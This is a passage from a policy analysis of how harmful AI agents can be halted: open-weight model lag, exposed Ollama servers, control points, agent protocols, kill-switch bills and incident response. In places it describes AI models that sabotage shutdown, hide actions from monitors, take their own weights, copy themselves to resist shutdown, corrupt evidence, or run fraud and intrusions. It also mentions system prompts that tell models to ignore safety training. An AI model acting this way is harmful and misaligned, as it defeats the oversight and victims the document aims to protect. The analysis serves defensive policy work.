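| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General ability | 175 days at release | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
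| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| The best that fit on one gaming GPU, to August 2025 | General ability | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |

The lag of open-weight models grows by a day each day until someone releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3. The measured lag also depends on the test. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

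AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also used simulated networks, including one where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they have no defenders.

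The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the big jumps in hacking ability seen in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. In July, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent closed models.

The figure for a single gaming GPU is the most relevant to a home operator, and it is more than a year old. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the practical lag may be longer. But small models were gaining faster than frontier models in one ranking based on users' preferences, which suggests the lag may have shrunk since.

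When judging a particular agent, whether a local model is good enough for its task matters more than the lag. RedMonk suggests that closed models became useful enough for practical work in November 2025, and that open-weight models reached that point between April and July 2026. The laptop agent can write a convincing sales email with a much less capable model, so if its provider cut it off, a small model on a gaming PC could probably take over. An agent that breaks into well-defended companies would lose much more capability by making the same switch, at least for some months.

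### What exposed Ollama servers show

Nobody knows how many agents already run on local models. The best-known attempt to count self-hosted models is *Silent Brothers*, a study by Censys, which scans the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. They looked for servers running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same computer, but its owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting.

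Over 293 days the scans found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries. Most appeared only intermittently. About 23,000, or 13%, accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings, and 36% appeared only once. SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million sightings, or about 24,700 a day. If the scans counted each server about once a day, roughly 25,000 were reachable on a typical day, a seventh of the 175,108 total. That total may also count some machines more than once, because internet providers often change the addresses of home connections.

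More than 48% of the servers advertised tool calling. Ollama lists tool calling as an ability of the model, and scanning the model server doesn't show whether an agent program is there to carry out the calls. The 48% is therefore better evidence of how many servers could supply an agent with a model than of how many do. SentinelLABS goes too far in taking it as a sign that the owners have connected their servers to outside software.

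The scans also missed every server whose owner kept the default setting, presumably the majority. Someone who runs a harmful agent at home has no reason to open its model to strangers. The study therefore gives no upper limit on the number of local agents. It gives no lower limit either, because many of the exposed servers may be running experiments that nobody has looked at for weeks.

The study is more useful for judging what these servers could do and who could switch them off. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters and need only 4 to 7 GB at 4 bits, consistent with the memory arithmetic above. Most of the servers were running models far smaller than the ones in the news. At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training, though the scans could see only some of the instructions.

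Some of the servers ran on hardware that their operators did not control, so they were not local in that sense. By one of the study's two classifications, 32% of the servers, about 56,000, were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which could switch them off.

SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network for 16% to 19% of the servers, and describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. Even when the type of network is unknown, the company that holds the internet address can often identify the customer, as with a rented server, though it may refuse to name them without a court order.

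An exposed server can also accept requests from a stranger's agent, so an operator without suitable hardware might use somebody else's. The server's owner then becomes a control point, probably without knowing it, and could end the agent's access by restoring the default setting.

### One copy and many copies

Barnett seems to disagree with Kryś and colleagues about how much the need for hardware limits the use of open-weight models. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. He thinks that once a dangerous model's weights are public, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running it. Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model does not spread its abilities widely, because running it at scale still takes specialized hardware. Most people can't afford that hardware, and its owners usually keep it in large clusters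 where somebody can intervene.

Barnett means one copy of the model, and Kryś and colleagues mean many. Let g be the number of GPUs that one copy needs, a the number of agents at work and b the number of agents that one copy can serve at the same time. The total is

GPUs needed = g × a / b

Running one agent on the one-trillion-parameter model takes 16 gaming cards, which fit in a spare room if the wiring can handle the load. If each copy of the model can serve 20 agents, running 1,200 agents, about the number in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, would take 60 copies and 960 cards. These would draw about 550 kilowatts at full load, so the operator would need something like a small data center, with a power contract and probably a landlord.

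Which figure matters depends on how much harm one copy can do. A spam operation can run on one copy of a small model. Barnett considers even a small cluster dangerous if it can run a model that can cause a catastrophe, or one that can speed up AI research enough to produce such a model. Kryś and colleagues have the better argument about agents that do harm by running in large numbers.

Companies that want open-weight models at scale can also rent them from hosts, which can refuse customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, Fireworks processes more tokens in a week than all of OpenRouter did in the last full week of November.

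Volunteers who pooled their machines in a peer-to-peer network could remove this limit. Barnett would instead discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing from large data centers. Hosting companies could then stop many agents that would otherwise run locally. But users would lose some of the benefits that AISI sees in open-weight models, such as keeping data private and having a model that no provider can change or retire.

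### Stopping the activity without the program

An agent on its operator's machine still needs an internet connection to affect anybody else. The internet provider can cut that connection, but this also disconnects the rest of the household, and the operator may be able to reconnect the agent through a phone.

Many mail servers reject messages sent straight from a home connection, so an agent moved to a laptop at home would still need a commercial email service, which can close its account. But websites generally trust home IP addresses, as SentinelLABS notes, so a site that blocks visitors from data centers would let the agent in. Registrars, stablecoin issuers and the recipients' mail services would have the same powers over it as before.

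An agent can be stopped without access to its model or program. If the email service closes the agent's account, mail services reject its new addresses, and its domain stops working, the program at home may keep writing offers for months without anyone receiving them.

The argument does hold for activity that needs nobody else's cooperation. Outsiders can stop an agent that writes malware for its operator only by getting to the machine. Agent protocols are irrelevant in this case because the agent isn't communicating with anyone, but that reason doesn't apply to agents that do communicate.

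### Hosted or local, platform or peer-to-peer

Whether the protocol matters for stopping an agent depends on where the agent's model runs. The table below compares agents that meet through a platform, which can close their accounts, with agents that use a peer-to-peer protocol such as ANP.

| | Agents meet through a platform | Agents find each other directly |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model provider can cut off the agent. The platform can also exclude it, which matters if it switches to another model. | The model provider can cut off the agent. No platform can exclude it, but a registrar can suspend the domain on which its identifier depends. |
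| Locally run model | The operator can stop the program. The platform can end the agent's dealings with every other agent on the platform. | The operator can stop the program. A registrar can suspend the domain, and other agents can refuse to deal with it, each on its own evidence unless they share warnings. |

When an agent runs on a hosted model, the protocol is a second line of defense, because the model provider can act under either kind of protocol. The platform adds most when the provider doesn't recognize the agent or when the program can switch to another model.

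When an agent's model runs locally, only the operator and the internet provider can interrupt the program from a distance. With fewer other control points left, the protocol has more influence on the outcome. A platform can shut the agent out of a whole market with one decision. Without a platform, its victims have to find out about it one at a time, unless the protocol lets them recognize it and warn each other. The argument that a local model makes the protocol matter less is therefore wrong for agents that do their harm through a protocol.

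### What a protocol can change

Suppose the laptop agent runs at home and sells only to a pool of 1,000 buyers' agents. It sends ten offers an hour, and the first defrauded buyer complains after 48 hours, when 480 of those agents have already received an offer.

If buyers cannot warn each other, the other 520 receive their offers over the next 52 hours. Now suppose the agent's identity depends on a registration that an authority can revoke. If the authority acts on the complaint immediately and the revocation reaches all buyers within five minutes, as the designers of the Agent Name Service intend, about one more offer gets through. The agent's program, model and hardware are the same in both cases.

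This result depends on several features of the protocol:

- Buyers need a stable *identity* to attach the complaint to. ANP's signed identifiers provide one, but the operator can abandon it for another.
- *Revocation* needs somebody who can withdraw the identity. Under ANP, only the companies behind the domain can do this against the owner's will. Buyers also have to check for it.
- *Discovery* determines how new buyers find the agent. A single directory could delist it for everybody, but under ANP another search service might keep it listed.
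- *Warnings* have to pass from one buyer to the next. Buyers need a shared list for this, like the blocklists that mail servers consult, because a signature doesn't show how a seller treated earlier customers.

ANP's end-to-end encryption makes all this harder, because a company that relays the messages can't see that the same seller is making the same false promise to hundreds of buyers. Only the buyers can, so warnings between them matter more. The encryption also protects honest businesses from a relay that reads their orders.

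The effect of these features depends on how quickly the operator can replace a lost identity. The formula for repeated takedowns, f = u / (u + d), applies here, where u is how long an identity lasts and d is how long it takes before buyers accept the next one. If each identity lasts 48 hours and buyers accept a new one after two, the agent can sell 96% of the time. If buyers refuse sellers whose identity is less than 30 days old, the share falls to 48/768, or about 6%.

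The 6% is optimistic, because an operator could prepare identities in advance, as people do with domain names. Limiting how many identities one person or payment card can register would help prevent this. Either rule would also burden honest newcomers, who would wait a month for their first sale. Still, the difference between 96% and 6% comes entirely from the identity rules, and it is the clearest evidence that protocol design makes a difference.

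A protocol affects only the activity that passes through it, and at present this limits its power to stop agents more than local models do. The real laptop agent mostly sends email. If 5% of its offers went to buyers' agents, a protocol that excluded it completely would stop only that 5%. Protocols will matter more if agents come to do more of their business with each other.

### Operators who would stop their agent, and those who would not

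An operator who is willing to stop an agent can do so even if its model runs locally. Suppose a small firm uses an open-weight model on its own hardware to order stock, and a fault makes the agent place every order five times. When the supplier calls, someone at the firm can close the program without a provider's help, and the firm's notes and records stay intact.

Finding the right person quickly is hard, especially at night or when the only trace of the agent is an identifier. Protocol designers could help by requiring each agent's public description to list a contact for faults, as domain registrations list one for abuse. Many owners of exposed Ollama servers would probably act if warned, since they may not realize that strangers can use their hardware. SentinelLABS points out that security teams have no contract with these owners and no authority over them. The owners' internet providers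 do have a contract with them and could pass on a warning.

An operator who has vanished may be easier to trace if the agent runs at home. An operator can rent a server under a false name from another continent, but a home internet connection has a subscriber at a street address. The agent's email service may have recorded the IP address from which the agent logs in, and with a court order, investigators can use it to find the subscriber. This doesn't work if the agent connects through a service that hides its IP address, or if the operator has put the machine somewhere else.

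If a known operator refuses to stop an agent, the police and courts can seize the computer if it is in their own country. If the operator is in a country that won't cooperate, the machine is out of reach, and services elsewhere can only refuse to deal with the agent. A local model makes the most difference in this case because it removes the companies that might have acted from abroad, such as an American model provider or a European host. A protocol's identity and warning features also matter most here, because stopping the agent depends almost entirely on services refusing it.

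Barnett describes a future case in which an AI system with no operator obtains computing power, copies its own weights to new servers and adapts to attempts to shut it down. He thinks stopping a catastrophically dangerous system of this kind could be extraordinarily difficult, though other systems might spread widely and do little harm. Each copy would still need enough memory to run. A system that needs 500 GB could run on far fewer machines than one that fits on a gaming PC, and the owners of those larger machines are more likely to notice unauthorized use of their GPUs.

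## Ordering a halt and combining partial ones

An email service, host or registrar that finds the laptop fraud among its customers can close the account under its own terms, without an order. An order matters when a company refuses to act or fears that a customer it stops by mistake will sue. Even with an order, one company's halt usually ends only part of the activity, so whoever is responding has to decide which halts to combine and when to use each.

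### Laws that already provide for a halt

The power to order a halt mostly comes from laws that are not specific to AI. A court can order a host to cut off a customer, and the US government used export controls to order the suspension that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. AI laws add little, as only seven of the forty instruments Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contain binding stopping requirements. None of the forty fully covers how the parties should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve and when the system may run again.

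The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A business that uses such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order the suspension, on what evidence, and when operation may resume. The laptop agent would fall outside these rules because selling computers by email is not a high-risk use. Even if the rules applied, its operator would ignore a stop button.

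Korea's law on intelligent information services provides for an "emergency shutdown", but according to Perez only when a government agency requests it. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and suppliers to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also demand a suspension or recall. All three laws are aimed at companies that make, supply or use AI systems. They create no new power over the registrar that sold the laptop agent its domain or the company that issues its stablecoins.

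In the United States, Perez found no AI-specific legal instrument that grants the power to halt a running system. A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI expressly does not authorize mandatory approval before release. State AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures from companies but don't let officials interrupt a system.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and rival bills

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving services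 to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate measure after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
- a model conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
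- a model pursues a goal that nobody intended, for example by getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers.

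The bill covers less than its title suggests. It applies to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and to companies that offer them to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this excludes unreleased models, and it excludes new models until at least the following January because they earned nothing the year before. Incidents during structured testing don't count either. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, which prompted much of the interest in kill switches, began in a test of OpenAI's models, so lawyers could argue over whether the bill would have applied once the agents left the test environment. Homeland Security could close some of these gaps, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

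The laptop fraud would not trigger an order, because the agent is doing what its operator intended and its victims have lost far less than $100 million.

Other proposals differ mainly in who decides. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a House bill from July. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) covers the AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) covers a draft that senators were negotiating in September.

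| Proposal | Who would decide on a halt | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Introduced July 23 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company that developed the system | If people lose control of the system | Fast-track attempt failed September 16 |
| Frontier Act (House) | The commerce secretary | If a company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July |
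| Senate draft | The federal government | If a model is unsafe | Under negotiation in mid-September |

Kennedy had asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Senator Rand Paul objected that the requirement was too open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early October, and any not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

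In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill immediately against an intrusion. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum. His point about speed is convincing for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which was over before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Homeland Security would first have to establish what had happened and consult two other officials. His point is weaker against the duty to maintain a way of stopping a model, which would help the company act on its own before any order arrived.

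### How often anybody stops a harmful system

Perez also studied how halts happen in practice, using about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded each case independently, under a protocol he had fixed in advance. They recorded what stopped the system, who stopped it and, if nothing did, whether anything could have.

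He kept 1,213 incidents for the analysis and found no stop in about 80% of them. Platforms or cloud providers made 34 of the 241 stops, or 14%. That is less than 3% of all the incidents, although these companies hold several of the control points an agent depends on.

The 80% figure probably overstates the number of missed opportunities. Some harms are over before anybody can react, and a company that quietly switches off a faulty system may never appear in a public report. Using two models reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but both might make the same mistake, such as assuming that nobody stopped a system because a news story doesn't mention it. Deciding whether somebody could have stopped a system also requires a judgment about events that never happened.

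Perez asked what had been missing in cases where a stop was possible but absent. For informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly clear legal authority, not the ability to intervene. For physical harms and agentic systems, it was mostly the technical means.

The laptop fraud belongs to both groups, since it is an economic harm that an agent carries out. It looks more like the first group, because half a dozen companies have the means to interrupt it and none has a clear duty to. Perez's examples of systems that act physically or autonomously are vehicles and robots, which are poor comparisons for a program that depends on commercial services. His finding about technical means applies better to an agent that runs on its operator's own hardware or moves between sealed machines.

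Perez concludes that existing institutions are weak against small harms that someone has to stop before they add up, and against catastrophes that unfold too fast for a court or agency to build a case. The laptop agent exploits the first weakness, because few firms would sue over a $300 deposit. He proposes an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure agents run on, and a legal duty to keep each part of an agentic system stoppable.

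### What to do first

Suppose a police cybercrime unit takes on the laptop agent on a Friday morning and the companies involved are willing to cooperate. The unit could work in this order:

1. *Preserve evidence.* The unit asks the two hosting companies, the model provider and the email service to keep their records, and the hosts copy the disks and memory of the running servers. The copies may reveal fallback models, spare domains and other wallets. The two copies of the agent send 1,000 offers an hour between them, so if the unit allows 15 minutes for this, about 250 more go out.
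2. *Revoke credentials.* The companies cancel all the agent's access keys at an agreed time, including those for fallback services, so that the program has nothing to switch to.
3. *Act at the fastest point.* The email service closes the account and deletes the scheduled offers still in its queue.
4. *Act at the point that holds longest.* For this agent, that is probably the wallet. The stablecoin issuer may take days to act, so the unit prepares the request during the first hour. The registrar can suspend the domain in the meantime.
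5. *Warn counterparties.* Firms that received an offer need to hear that they should not pay. Exchanges need the wallet addresses, and mail services and marketplaces need the domain and the wording of the offers.
6. *Watch for a restart.* The model provider looks for the same instructions on new accounts, mail services look for the same wording from new domains, and the unit follows the wallet. A fallback setting would show up within minutes, but an operator who returns to the fraud might take weeks.

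The order changes when every minute of delay causes serious damage. A company with an intruder in its systems should cut the connection at once and copy the evidence afterward.

### The October 2026 guide

On October 16, three US agencies published a voluntary guide to incidents of this kind. They were NIST, which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity arm. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for the most advanced AI. They wrote the guide mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision.

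National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* also advises organizations to preserve evidence before shutdown, including the model's weights, logs and the tool calls that their controls rejected. It recommends automatically shutting down the affected agents, pausing similar ones, revoking the credentials the agents reached and rebuilding compromised systems. It says people should verify the key facts and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a related model might share the faults of the one under investigation.

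The agencies go further on restarting than the police unit could. Before agents run again, the organization should test its monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms, and verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agents did. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover monitor failures as well as tampering with monitors.

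The guide does not cover the choice between the point where a halt takes effect fastest and the point where it lasts longest. An organization that runs its own agents controls the program, the credentials and the logs, so it can act on all of them at once. The police unit has to persuade a different company at each point, and some companies act faster than others.

The laptop agent also falls outside the guide's definition of a control incident, which is an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed. The agencies count an action as instructed even if the instruction came from an attacker who planted it in a web page the agent was reading. This makes sense for a laboratory that wants to know whether its model has departed from its task, but victims suffer the same harm whether or not anyone instructed the agent.

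Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guide leaves victims exposed. The agencies tell laboratories to set up channels for reports from outsiders and to notify anyone whose systems their agents compromised, including companies that were not the final target. But the guide gives no procedure for a company in Hugging Face's position, which doesn't yet know whose agents are attacking it. The practices are voluntary, though National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which could give victims something to cite in court.

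### Adding up partial halts

When two companies act against the same group of agents, their effects overlap. The effect of a halt is its reach multiplied by its hold. One day after the companies act, the model provider has stopped 35 of the laptop agent's 100 imitators, an effect of 0.35. If an email service used by 60 of the 100 also closes their accounts, and this alone would keep 40% of those 60 silent for a day, its effect is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

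Adding the two gives 0.59, but this counts twice any agent that both companies would have stopped. If the two effects are independent, an agent has to survive both halts to keep running, so the combined effect is

1 − (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.24) = 1 − 0.65 × 0.76 ≈ 0.51

About 51 of the 100 agents are silent. A third company's halt, with an effect of 0.2, would raise this to about 60, so each additional company adds less than it would achieve alone.

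The halts' effects often aren't independent, because the same agents tend to survive every halt. An operator who checks on an agent daily can replace both a model and an email account, while an abandoned agent may be unable to replace either. Suppose 40 of the 100 imitators are unattended and the other 60 have attentive operators. The table assumes the halts are independent within each group.

| Agents | Number | Stopped by the model provider alone | Stopped by the email service alone | Stopped by at least one |
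|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended | 40 | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| Attended | 60 | 5 | 4 | About 9 |
| All | 100 | 35 | 24 | About 44 |

Each company stops as many agents as before, but together they stop 44 instead of 51. If the model provider could stop every agent that the email service could, the combined effect would be only 0.35. Someone who knows each company's total but not the overlap can therefore say only that the two together stop between 35 and 59 agents.

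That range assumes that neither halt makes the other more effective, but freezing wallets can make a server shutdown last longer by leaving the agents unable to pay for new servers. Suppose the largest hosting company shuts down 40 of the 100 agents, and a month later 32 of them are back on servers they rented elsewhere. The company's effect after a month is 0.08. If frozen wallets had left 12 of those 32 unable to pay a new host, 20 agents would have stayed offline and the effect would have been 0.20.

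A second control point is therefore most useful if it blocks the way agents would get around the first. Closing accounts at a second model provider that the agents use as a fallback may achieve more than closing accounts at a larger one that few of them could switch to.

### How a halt goes wrong

If one company acts hours before the others, its action alerts the operator. For example, if the email service closes the laptop agent's account at 9 a.m. and the hosting companies don't act until 3 p.m., an attentive operator has six hours to empty the wallet, copy the notes and wipe the servers. A public warning to victims can also alert the operator, so it should go out just after the accounts close. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to notify its users of an emergency order where practicable. That would help a hospital switch to a backup system, but it could also alert a fraudster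 who uses the same model.

Logs can disappear even if nobody wipes them. The October guide recommends running agents on single-use machines, which limits what an agent can leave behind for later copies. When such a machine shuts down, its logs are lost unless they have been sent elsewhere. The logs also have to be beyond the agent's reach. Perez warns that an agentic system can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it.

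Halts can also leave transactions unfinished. Suppose a provider cuts off the Lisbon wholesaler's agent after it has paid the courier but before it has recorded the booking. When the agent restarts, it will find no courier in its notes and may pay for another. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set sequence. The equivalent for a lawful agent is to refuse new tasks first and let payments in progress finish. If that is impossible, someone should compare its notes with the bank's and the courier's records before restarting it. A fraudulent agent doesn't need such a careful shutdown, but its victims' payments still need attention, because an exchange may still be able to hold a deposit that has not yet left.

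A halt also stops uninvolved agents if the people ordering it can't tell which ones are involved. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that failing to grasp the scope of an incident can lead to excessive suspension of whole systems. Suppose a model provider suspends every account that sends out offers of refurbished laptops and asks for a deposit, which catches the 70 fraudulent accounts but also 200 honest dealers. The honest dealers are the most likely to complain, so the provider needs someone to read their appeals that same day.

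The AI Kill Switch Act gives a right of appeal only to the company that receives the order. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and Homeland Security then has five days to decide. The order stays in force throughout, and the request fails if Homeland Security doesn't answer. A dealer who depends on the model could be without it for a week before the company learns whether it has to go to court.
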